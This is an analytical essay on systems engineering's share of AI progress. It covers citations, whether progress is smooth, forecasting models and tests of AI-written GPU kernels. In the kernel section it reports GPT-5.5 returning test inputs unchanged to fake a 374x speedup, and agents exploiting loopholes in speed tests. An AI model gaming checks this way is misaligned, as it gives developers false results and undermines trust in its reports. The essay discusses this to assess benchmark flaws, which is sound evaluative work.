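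In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker doubts the value of scale itself and argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her examples, as summarized in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), include Llama 3 8B beating Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beating BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance on actual tasks.

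The model comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. By the 6ND rule, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. The examples also date from 2024 or earlier. But if Hooker is right that extra compute is losing its value, part of engineering's contribution is too, because engineering that yields ten times as much useful compute is worth no more than the extra compute itself.

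### Search and learning applied to engineering

The bitter lesson might eventually apply to engineering too. A hand-tuned kernel relies on detailed human knowledge of one chip, and FlashAttention's developers have had to redesign theirs for each new generation of chips. By Sutton's reasoning, programs that search for good kernels or learn to write them should outperform hand-tuning as computation gets cheaper. In one of Barham and Isard's tests, a compiler produced a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one after about 17 minutes of searching. More recently, Meta used AI agents to port kernels to AMD's chips.

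If this continues, the essay's lesson would be that engineers' hand-made solutions are temporary, though they may still have been indispensable until now. The change is also incomplete, since Meta's agents still depended on its engineers' tuning rules, the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expects computation to replace.

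## Why published history credits ideas over infrastructure

Sutton's history of AI mentions special hardware and software only in passing, and the usual lists of breakthroughs omit engineering. Some imbalance would be fair, since engineering accounted for about 22% of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for 78%. Citations, the easiest form of credit to count, give a more mixed picture than the histories do.

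### What citation counts show

Citation counts are comparable only if they come from the same index at the same time. A page on the *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (NeurIPS), one of the main AI conferences, gives such counts for 20 papers, which seem to be the conference's most cited papers published since 2019. The list therefore omits the transformer paper, from the 2017 conference. The counts date from around June 2026 and apparently come from the search engine Semantic Scholar.

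| Paper | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 54,053 |
| PyTorch, a software library for neural networks | 2019 | 49,641 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2022 | 18,387 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 15,489 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | not in the top 20, so under 4,736 |

The human feedback paper appeared at the same conference in the same year as FlashAttention and has at least 3.9 times as many citations. But PyTorch, which is also infrastructure, has only 8% fewer citations than GPT-3. GPT-3 is hard to classify because its architecture was nearly the same as GPT-2's, and its main novelty was a model too large to train on any single chip of the time. Researchers who cite GPT-3 therefore give some credit to the engineering behind it without naming that engineering.

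FlashAttention is also well known. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it seventh among more than 2,000 papers from NeurIPS 2022, based on citations in papers and patents. Paper Digest also ranks FlashAttention-2 fourth at ICLR 2024, another large AI conference, and the transformer paper first at NeurIPS 2017.

Megatron-LM, ZeRO, vLLM and the mixed-precision paper were published outside NeurIPS, so they are not in the NeurIPS table. Counts from other indexes can't replace the missing figures because they vary too much. FlashAttention, by Dao and colleagues, has 1,710 citations in Scopus, a large citation database, but only 321 in Awesome LLM Papers, an online list. *ZeRO* (2019), by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, has 358 on the same list. The vLLM paper, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, has 2,106 on another site.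 In Scientific American, the information scientist Alberto Martín Martín calls raw citation counts "crude metrics".

The citation gap between the transformer and FlashAttention papers is too large to be explained by the choice of database. According to Van Noorden (2025), in *Science's Golden Oldies*, papers published in 2023 alone cited *Attention Is All You Need* between 9,395 and 19,348 times, depending on the database. Even the lowest figure is about twice the most lifetime citations that FlashAttention could have, based on the NeurIPS table.

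Systems research in general is well cited. *Citation analysis of computer systems papers* followed 2,088 papers from 50 systems conferences held in 2017. After five years, only 1.5% had no citations, and 12.8% had at least 100. MapReduce, Google's 2004 system for processing data on large clusters, had 20,882 citations in the University of Illinois' *OSDI* list from about 2018. Outside computing, too, the most cited papers often describe tools. In Nature's *The top 100 papers*, the vast majority of the papers listed described experimental methods or software, and the most cited was a 1951 paper describing a test for measuring protein.

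### Use without citation

Researchers often don't cite the software they use. Dao and colleagues include a request with the FlashAttention code: "Please cite and credit FlashAttention if you use it." But PyTorch has included a version of FlashAttention since 2023, so a programmer who calls the library's standard attention function may be running it without knowing. If the programmer's paper cites any software, it will probably cite PyTorch rather than FlashAttention.

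The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for a similar process, in which a contribution becomes so standard that people stop naming its source. Mixed-precision training is a likely example, since almost every developer of large language models uses it and few readers would expect a citation. The transformer is also standard, but authors have a reason to cite it because they have to describe their model's architecture. They can describe the model completely without mentioning the kernels used to train it.

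Engineers can sometimes get credit for infrastructure by writing a paper about it for others to cite. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* reports that the second most cited paper of the century, a 2001 guide to analysing gene expression data, was written because journal reviewers had rejected references to a technical manual. PyTorch had been in use for more than two years before its developers presented their NeurIPS paper. A library without such a paper can be just as useful but hardly appear in the citation record.

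### One name and many small changes

A named idea usually has one paper that explains it and a short list of authors. Much infrastructure work consists of many changes to a code base, few of which would fill a paper. Most of the software changes that NVIDIA listed for its DeepSeek-V3 benchmark result gained a few percent each. Together they are worth a great deal on an expensive run, but a historian of AI would be unlikely to spend a paragraph on dividing work more evenly among pipeline stages.

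FlashAttention became famous partly because it can be described as one main idea with a memorable name. It also gets much of the credit for the running softmax, which Milakov and Gimelshein published four years earlier.

Published accounts can also name a model and leave out the engineering that made it possible. Reddi (2026) recalls in *The Model Is Not the Product* that Alex Krizhevsky had to split AlexNet between two graphics chips in 2012 because neither had enough memory for the whole network. Histories describe AlexNet as the model that proved deep neural networks could work, and rarely mention the code that ran it on two chips.

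Experimental papers could correct this by measuring what each change contributed, but many don't. In a 2018 critique of machine learning research, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that authors often fail to identify where their gains come from. An author may credit a new architecture for an improvement that came mostly from careful tuning. They cited a study in which well-tuned LSTMs beat newer designs that had supposedly surpassed them.

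Their complaint is mostly about tuning, but systems work has another disadvantage. Papers usually compare models by accuracy, and a faster kernel that computes the same function leaves accuracy unchanged. Its benefit shows up as a larger model, more training tokens or a lower cost, and readers can easily attribute the first two to the team's ambition or budget. Measuring that benefit directly on a large model would mean training something like Llama 3.1 405B a second time with worse software, which is too expensive.

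The engineers' own estimates cannot replace such tests. In *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues wrote that the parameter count of the largest dense models had grown more than 1,000-fold in three years, while the memory of a single chip had grown only fivefold, from 16 to 80 GB. They concluded that system innovations were the main support for the growth. The remaining factor of 200 required software that could pool memory across chips, but it also required buying more chips. Parameter count is also a poor measure of capability.

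### A conference for systems work

Reviewers at the large AI conferences judge originality along with quality, clarity and significance. A faster version of an existing program can save millions of dollars and still score poorly on originality. Systems conferences may welcome the same work, but fewer machine learning researchers read their proceedings. *Publications Related to AI Efficiency*, a reading list by a researcher in the field, shows how widely such papers are scattered across conferences. vLLM appeared at a conference on operating systems, ZeRO-Infinity at one on supercomputing and FlashAttention at NeurIPS.

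Researchers from both fields responded by founding their own conference, which grew out of workshops at NeurIPS and other machine learning, systems and database conferences. It first met in 2018 as SysML and was later renamed MLSys. Talwalkar, Smith and Zaharia (2019) collected the papers from the second meeting, at Stanford, in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Machine Learning and Systems*.

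Ratner, Alistarh and colleagues (2019), in *MLSys*, describe plans for a conference with half of its programme committee from systems and half from machine learning. It would welcome work that improved something other than predictive accuracy. Experts from both fields would review every paper together, so a paper on a clever kernel would not depend on reviewers who knew only one field.

The founders wrote in *MLSys* that they aimed to close the gap between what machine learning promised and how usable it was in practice. They didn't say that engineers were getting too little credit, but they would have had less reason to start a conference if the existing ones had served this work well. A separate conference may also have a drawback, since people who write general AI papers can overlook its proceedings.

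### What companies keep secret

OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The report does list contributors by the work they did. Its pre-training headings include compute cluster scaling, distributed training infrastructure, hardware correctness and "training run babysitting", but the report doesn't explain what the people listed under them did.

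Researchers cited the report widely even though it did not describe its methods. Zeta Alpha, which makes a search tool for research papers, counted 3,384 citations and ranked it fourth among the AI papers of 2023. Most researchers presumably cited it as a reference for the model itself. OpenAI's infrastructure team had contributed to one of the year's most cited AI papers, but other engineers could learn almost nothing from it about training a large model.

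Companies keep algorithms secret too, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the imbalance. University researchers can often rediscover an algorithmic idea and test it on a few chips, but without a cluster of 16,000 chips, they can't easily work out how to recover from failures on one. So when a company keeps both kinds of knowledge to itself, outsiders are more likely to publish the algorithmic part. Some engineering knowledge is also tacit, and would be hard to publish even if companies wanted to.

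Some companies do publish details of their engineering, which makes their work unusually visible. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's network, storage and failures during training. It has become a standard source on large training runs, partly because Meta's competitors disclosed so little.

### Technicians and data workers

Scientific papers have long left out this kind of labour. *The Invisible Technician* (1989), by the historian Steven Shapin, describes the paid assistants in the laboratory of the 17th-century chemist Robert Boyle. They built and operated much of the equipment and often made the observations, but Boyle seldom named them in his writings. He was more likely to mention them when something had gone wrong.

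Infrastructure still attracts attention mainly when it fails. Reddi argues in an essay that people pay too little attention to the systems around a model, but the essay's example from Llama 3 is the training run's frequent interruptions. The parallel with Boyle's laboratory has limits, though. Shapin connects the assistants' invisibility with their position as servants, whose word carried little authority, whereas systems engineers at AI companies are well-paid professionals whose names often appear on the papers.

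Data work is a closer modern parallel. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for a 2021 paper whose title quotes one of them: *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. Collecting and checking data brought less recognition than building models, although poor data caused serious failures later. Data work is therefore under-credited too, and some of the credit that engineers don't receive in published histories might properly belong to data workers.

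Writers who want to correct the imbalance sometimes overstate their case. Reddi says that Google engineers audited their production systems in 2015 and found that the model made up about 5% of the code. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", by D. Sculley and colleagues, suggests only that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code, and does not present this as the result of an audit. Lines of code are also a weak measure of importance, since a few lines can define a whole architecture.

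### Fame, prizes and rank

Scholars, the public and colleagues inside a company can value the same work differently. Infrastructure gets the least recognition in popular accounts. arXiv lists 123 links from blogs to *Attention Is All You Need* and 3 to Rajbhandari's *ZeRO* (2019). This is a crude measure, and the transformer paper is two years older and matters to many more readers, but the difference is in the expected direction.

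DeepSeek is the main exception. Over several days in February 2025, it open-sourced much of its infrastructure, including an attention kernel, a library for sending tokens to experts, FP8 matrix multiplication, a pipeline schedule and a file system. Developers widely praised the releases. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had made the company famous a month earlier, and the same code from an unknown company might have received much less praise. Merton described this pattern in 1968 as the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work.

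Public accounts of DeepSeek may even give engineering too much credit. Reddi contrasts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 with an estimated $100 million or more for GPT-4, and attributes the saving to engineering that chip export controls forced on the company. But the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B suggests that V3's low cost came mainly from needing fewer operations. Reddi also treats the fact that DeepSeek published its 2025 infrastructure paper at a computer architecture conference as proof of where the real innovation happened. But a paper on hardware design would suit such a conference even if most of the gains had come from algorithms.

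Prizes have gone to both ideas and infrastructure. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for deep learning. Jack Dongarra received the 2021 award for numerical algorithms and software libraries that let scientific programs keep up with faster computers. His work includes standard routines for matrix operations, predecessors of the ones that now take up most of a training run. Tri Dao's website lists Stanford's first Open Source Software Prize, in 2024, for FlashAttention.

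Systems engineers can also rise to the top of AI organisations. Dao is an assistant professor at Princeton and the chief scientist of Together AI, which he co-founded. Rickard, in *Distributed Systems and AI*, points to Jeff Dean, who started out working on compilers and went on to lead Google's AI research, and to Greg Brockman, an infrastructure engineer who co-founded OpenAI and became its president. These three careers are exceptional, and two of the men co-founded the companies where they hold their posts. It is harder to find out whether an ordinary kernel engineer earns as much as an ordinary researcher, because AI companies rarely publish pay by speciality.

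## Whether many small improvements imply continuous progress

Most of the software changes NVIDIA listed for its DeepSeek-V3 benchmark result gained between 4% and 8% each. If AI progress comes mainly from accumulating changes of this size, no single change can shift the trend much, and progress should be continuous.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

Progress is discontinuous when one step covers many years of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's survey of historical technologies, calculates the size of a jump in years:

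discontinuity = progress in the step / past progress per year − years the step took

Suppose a technology has reached 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it covers 10 to 100 years of progress, large if it covers at least 100, and robust if AI Impacts judged it a clear departure from the past trend.

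The result depends on how one extends the past trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treats past progress as linear or exponential. On those assumptions, the SS Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of its time. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and by that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

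*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) surveys 38 trends, 12 of which had at least one large and robust discontinuity. Ten events were responsible, including the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

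Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

### Forty gains of 15%

Forty improvements of 15% each multiply to 1.15^40, or about 268. A single 268-fold improvement gives the same total, but all at once rather than in small steps. The table assumes four of the small improvements per year.

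| End of year | Forty gains of 15% | One jump in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 29 | 1 |
| 8 | 88 | 1 |
| 10 | 268 | 268 |

In the gradual history, efficiency grows by 75% a year, and each improvement is worth three months of progress. Someone who extended the trend from year 4 would predict year 10 correctly, whereas the other history would have no trend to extend. The NanoGPT speedrun resembled the gradual history, since 20 records cut the training time 15-fold, an average gain of about 15% per record.

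Economists found small improvements important in older industries too. Samuel Hollander, in a 1965 study of DuPont's rayon plants, and John Enos, in a 1962 study of oil refining, both concluded that minor technical changes accounted for much of the fall in costs. But both industries also adopted major new processes, so these studies are better evidence that small changes add up than that costs fell smoothly.

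A jump measured in years of progress must be very large to count as a discontinuity in a field that improves quickly. A 268-fold jump equals about 280 years of progress on a trend of 2% a year, but only ten years on a trend of 75% a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months. At that pace, even a tenfold gain, the upper end of the systems factor, would put the field only 2.3 years ahead if it arrived all at once. AI could therefore change very abruptly by most people's standards without a ten-year discontinuity.

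An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives another reason to expect smooth progress: each component of a large system is only a small part of the whole. In its example, if one of an economy's 100 equally important parts grew tenfold, the total would rise by only 9%.

That reasoning works for an economy because its output is the sum of its parts. The factors in training efficiency multiply, so a tenfold gain in one of them raises the total tenfold. If one of the forty gains were tenfold and the other 39 were about 9% each, the total would still be 268-fold. Nearly all the improvements would be small, but the largest would deliver almost seven years of ordinary progress at once. Having many small gains is therefore not enough for smooth progress, which also requires that no gain be very large.

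### Christiano and Yudkowsky on small improvements

The best-known debate about this is between two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It continues a 2008 debate, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance through many people's improvements over decades.

In a discussion transcript published with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano bases his case on two generalizations: that it "generally takes a lot of stuff to make something valuable", and that more people work on a problem when the potential returns are larger. Together they imply that a field with many researchers has already used up its easy gains, so any great advance will take many further improvements. Christiano considers this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning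 and semiconductors. The Wright brothers could surprise the world because few people were working on aircraft, and their plane needed a great deal of improvement before it was worth much.

Yudkowsky agrees that valuable technology often takes a lot of work, but denies that this makes progress smooth. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argues that an AI system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It contained little new technology, yet in his view it broke the trend in Go performance.

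His other example, DeepMind's protein-structure prediction program AlphaFold 2, is closer to systems engineering. Yudkowsky supposes that most of its components had precedents in the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them. If he is right, many modest improvements can produce a jump when one company accumulates them and releases them together. Outsiders might then see a sudden leap even if the company's own engineers saw steady progress from week to week.

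Yudkowsky is right that the conclusion needs more premises. Christiano also has to assume that partial versions of a technology are already useful and that several groups will build them. His reason is that developers try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage. That makes useful precursors likely, but it doesn't guarantee that each improvement in the technology brings a similar improvement in what it can do.

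### When a small step crosses a threshold

Yudkowsky's clearest counterexample to smooth progress is a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and raising it by 0.2% can turn a shrinking reaction into a growing one. At 0.999, only 0.005% of the original activity remains after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, activity grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

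Thresholds also explain some of the largest jumps in the historical survey. Early aeroplanes flew about as fast as ocean liners sailed, but for years they couldn't cross an ocean. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' plane had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, when planes had the necessary range, they were around four times as fast as the fastest liners. This produced a discontinuity of 351 years by one of the survey's measures, although the planes had improved gradually.

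A training run crosses a similar threshold when the model first fits in one chip's memory. A model with 6 billion parameters needs about 96 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. An improvement that saves 10% brings this to 86 GB, which is still too much for an 80 GB chip. Another 10% brings it to 78 GB, and the model fits. The two improvements save about the same amount of memory, but only after the second can a developer train the model without splitting it across chips.

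Tracking the right quantity often makes it possible to predict when a threshold will be crossed. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Grace points out that someone watching rockets get faster in the 1950s could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons delivery. In AI, too, steady improvements in memory use or reliability may give more warning of a jump than the performance measure they eventually affect.

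AI Impacts' figures leave out cases in which a measure first rises above zero. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats these cases separately because every new measure has to start somewhere. The first system to do something entirely new may therefore not count as a discontinuity, although much of Yudkowsky's worry is about such systems.

### Spending can hide a jump or cause one

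Steady growth in spending on compute may make progress look smooth even when inventions arrive unevenly. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in physical compute adds about two doublings of effective compute a year, and better algorithms add about 1.4. If algorithmic progress had stopped for a year while physical compute kept growing at the same rate, effective compute would still have quadrupled. An invention that halved the compute needed would have put the field only about three and a half months ahead at the combined rate.

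But spending can also cause a jump, and this may be what happened in Go. Christiano said he would measure progress in Go by how fast the programs' ratings rose with time or with spending on research and development. He guessed that the trend would roughly continue after accounting for the shift from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. He admitted he didn't know the history in detail, and neither he nor Yudkowsky presented spending data.

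If Christiano is right about Go, large jumps are most likely in neglected fields, where one company can suddenly spend far more than anyone had before. AI as a whole is no longer neglected, which favours his view. By the same reasoning, a jump is still possible in a neglected part of AI, such as a new type of model whose kernels nobody has yet optimized.

### Large ideas with gradual effects

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the reconstructed efficiency gain, which contradicts the premise that capability comes from many modest multipliers. Systems engineering fits the premise better, but some of its steps are also large. FlashAttention alone made one GPT-2 training run 67% faster.

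Large ideas can still have gradual effects. The transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage would amount to almost six years of progress at one doubling every 8.4 months. But the advantage grows with compute, so developers gained it over several years as their training runs got bigger. The Chinchilla rule, whose 3.7-fold gain equals about 16 months of progress at the same rate, was easier to adopt all at once.

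These conversions understate the jumps if progress was slower before the transformer, because the 8.4-month doubling time is an average over a period that includes the transformer's introduction. Even so, they suggest that progress can be roughly continuous without coming from many small improvements. A smooth trend is therefore poor evidence that many small improvements caused it.

### A bend in the capabilities index

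Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, called the Capabilities Index. The index is therefore a better test of whether overall progress is smooth than any single benchmark. The best models' scores show no obvious jump. Their growth sped up in April 2024, by Epoch's estimate, and was fairly steady afterward.

AI Impacts' measure would barely register a doubling in the pace of a trend, because a model released one year later is only one year ahead of the old trend. After five years, however, the field has made as much progress as the old rate would have produced in ten. A forecast based on the old rate would be badly wrong even though no single step was large.

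Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 in the history of technology with at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sharp change in rate without a discontinuity, as in Epoch's index, is unusual.

Progress made up of small improvements can speed up without any of them getting larger. In the example of forty gains, progress runs at 75% a year. If engineers began to find eight improvements a year instead of four, it would rise to about 206% a year, with every gain still at 15%. The accumulation argument is therefore a reason to expect small steps, but not to expect them at a constant rate. That rate depends on how many people look for improvements, how much they can spend on testing them, and whether a new idea has created more things to improve.

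All three could have contributed in 2024. Investment was growing quickly, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. o1 came too late to have started the speed-up but may have helped sustain it. The index can't be used to distinguish these causes, because it measures only how well the finished models performed.

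## What this means for forecasting AI progress

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI capability assume that the work behind it will continue. They can easily overlook systems engineering, because its effects are usually included in broader measures such as the price of computation.

### Where the models put engineering

Around 2020, after the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues and the release of GPT-3, many forecasters turned from asking which breakthroughs were missing to extrapolating how much compute developers could buy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known example. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how many operations it might take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She then projected spending on training, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress to estimate when somebody could afford to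 train such a system.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses similar quantities but lets AI speed up the research that improves hardware and software. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, also combines training compute with software efficiency, and it models how AI takes over coding and research. In simplified form:

effective compute = spending × useful FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

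Utilization, number formats and reliability belong in the middle term because they change the cost of each operation, not the number of operations a model needs. But a forecaster who takes the terms from different sources can easily count the same gain twice.

| Engineering gain | Where it belongs | How it can count twice |
|---|---|---|
| Higher utilization | Useful FLOP per dollar | Measuring algorithmic progress by training time, which also falls when chips are busier |
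| Shorter number formats | Useful FLOP per dollar | Combining the peak rate for 4-bit numbers with the utilization of a 16-bit run |
| Fewer interruptions | Useful FLOP per dollar | Adding the gain to a compute trend based on finished runs, which already reflects it |
| Cheaper inference | Amount of AI research labour | Adding the gain to a token-price trend that already reflects it |

On NVIDIA's GB200, the number-format mistake would overstate useful compute by a factor of four.

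*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given capability, but suggests training time as a simple way to measure it. The time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 700 since 2019. By the estimates given earlier, a factor of 17 to 26 of that came from faster processing rather than fewer operations. Multiplying the 700 by a trend in useful compute would therefore count the faster processing twice. The paper avoids this in its own calculation by using an estimate based on operations.

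Counting the whole systems factor of 3 to 10 twice would add 1.6 to 3.3 doublings of effective compute. At the historical rate of about 3.4 doublings a year, that would bring a forecast forward by six to twelve months. This matters for a forecast of next year's models but is small compared with the uncertainty in Cotra's estimate of the operations needed, which spans many orders of magnitude.

Forecasts based on continued scaling also depend on engineers keeping larger clusters working. Suppose a developer made its cluster ten times larger, but utilization fell from 40% to 21% and the share of time the cluster was running fell from 90% to 50%. The cluster would then produce only 2.9 times as much useful compute. Holding utilization constant in a forecast means assuming that engineers will prevent such losses, even if the forecaster attributes no progress to them.

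### How much room is left

Some of these gains have a fixed limit, which is an argument for longer timelines. Cunningham and colleagues note that kernels at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. A training run at 40% utilization can speed up by at most a factor of 2.5, or about 2.1 if chips can reach only 85% of their claimed peak. Raising the share of time the run is active from 90% to 100% adds a factor of 1.1. Together, the two have a theoretical maximum of about 2.8, which equals only nine months of growth in physical training compute at its past rate of two doublings a year.

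Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4. If each further halving doubled the arithmetic rate, going from 4 bits to 1 would make arithmetic four times faster, but training would have to work with much coarser rounding, since a 2-bit number can take only four values and a 1-bit number only two. The gains from 4 bits have been modest so far. In the AMD experiments described earlier, replacing FP8 with MXFP4 made training 9–10% faster overall.

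A systems factor of 3 to 10 over the six years since 2020 amounts to 0.26 to 0.55 doublings of effective compute a year. If this improvement stopped while everything else continued at the historical rate, effective compute would grow 8–16% more slowly, and a milestone ten years away would move to 11 or 12 years away. The delay would be longer if engineers also failed to keep larger clusters running efficiently.

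However, past bottlenecks have kept moving, which has given engineers new things to improve. Memory traffic limited the first attention kernels, and computing exponentials limited later ones. Larger clusters made communication and failures more important, and reinforcement learning made inference part of training. A new chip can also bring back an old problem, as when JAX started out slow on the GB300 and then became nearly ten times as fast. But a forecaster who has counted the new chip's peak rate as hardware progress and assumed normal utilization has already included this last kind of gain, because the engineers' work only brings utilization up to the assumed level.

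A new source of gains is also limited by the share of total chip time it affects. Suppose generating rollouts and learning from them each take half of the chip time. Generating rollouts ten times faster would cut the total to 55% of the original, and even if generating them took no time, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress is fast while the improving part accounts for most of the total and slows when another part becomes the bottleneck.

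### Kernels written by AI

The main argument for shorter timelines is that AI might automate much of this engineering early. Writing a kernel has a clear goal, and a computer can often test the kernel's speed and output within seconds. It is much harder to tell whether a new architecture will help in a large model.

Google DeepMind reported an early success in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found a 23% speedup for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which compares kernel-writing systems, lists AlphaEvolve's benchmarks as internal and mathematical, so outsiders can't easily repeat the kernel tests.

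Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives every new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

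Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the number of operations stayed the same, the code must have started below 2% of the chip's peak. A training run already at 40% of peak could not speed up that much. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows rapid improvement.

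Claude has also helped with reliability. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

### What independent tests found

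Independent tests of AI-written kernels are less favourable. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether models can write faster replacements for 250 pieces of standard PyTorch code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two serious problems with it.

One was a slow baseline. The standard code multiplied matrices in FP32, although a single line of code makes PyTorch use the chip's much faster matrix units through TF32. A model could therefore get a large "speedup" just by using those units.

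The test inputs were also all between 0 and 1. One problem asked for a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test input by its shape and returned it unchanged. It passed the test with a reported speedup of 374 times. The researchers added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes such a kernel because ReLU should then return zeros.

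With the faster baseline and hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. It was still the best of the seven models, and none matched PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. On problems that combined several operations, the slow baseline had inflated GPT-5.5's average more than cheating had. Correcting the baseline cut that average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85.

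The kernels can still be useful despite an average speedup below 1, because a developer could keep only the faster ones. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of single-operation problems and 65% of combined ones. But 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which could be a problem in a model that barely fits on its chips. In the test, each model made five separate attempts without feedback, whereas an agent can measure a kernel and revise it.

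Agents that can revise their work have also exploited flaws in speed tests. *CompoundingKernel* notes that the apparent speedups of an earlier system, AI CUDA Engineer, came from loopholes. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times for a mixture-of-experts kernel because of how the test software reused inputs. The developers added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. People also set the correctness tests and redirected the agents when the search stalled.

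Kernels that are faster in isolation may help little in a complete system. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 133 tasks from 11 real models, comparing their kernels against those in production software. The agents' kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation, but whole models ran at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

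Part of the difficulty was combining kernels. Of the agents' winning kernels for complete layers, 37% failed when run with the agents' own lower-level kernels. When the agents rewrote the layers on top of fixed lower-level kernels, the number of correct layers rose from 45 to 80. Isolated tests also failed to predict which agent would do better in complete models. Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, at every level in isolation, but KDA scored three times as high in complete models.

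*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six agents on problems from a fleet of more than 10,000 chips that serve models to users. None matched the kernels already in use, and the best reached 10.7% of the estimated hardware limit. Some avoided the task by calling PyTorch. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests but used the required kernel language in only 43.8% of cases.

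These results weaken the claim that AI has already automated kernel writing, but not the argument that it could do so soon. The flaws are in the tests, and developers can fix them. The flaws also show that engineering work is easy to check only after somebody has chosen a fair baseline, varied inputs and a realistic system to test in. Some work remains expensive to check even then. Developers can test a kernel on one chip, but to test a method for recovering from failures on 100,000 chips, they eventually need a cluster of that size.

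### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun tests agents on code that people have already optimized heavily. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents. In July, it compared the cost of improvements made by agents and by people, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become better value than the agent.

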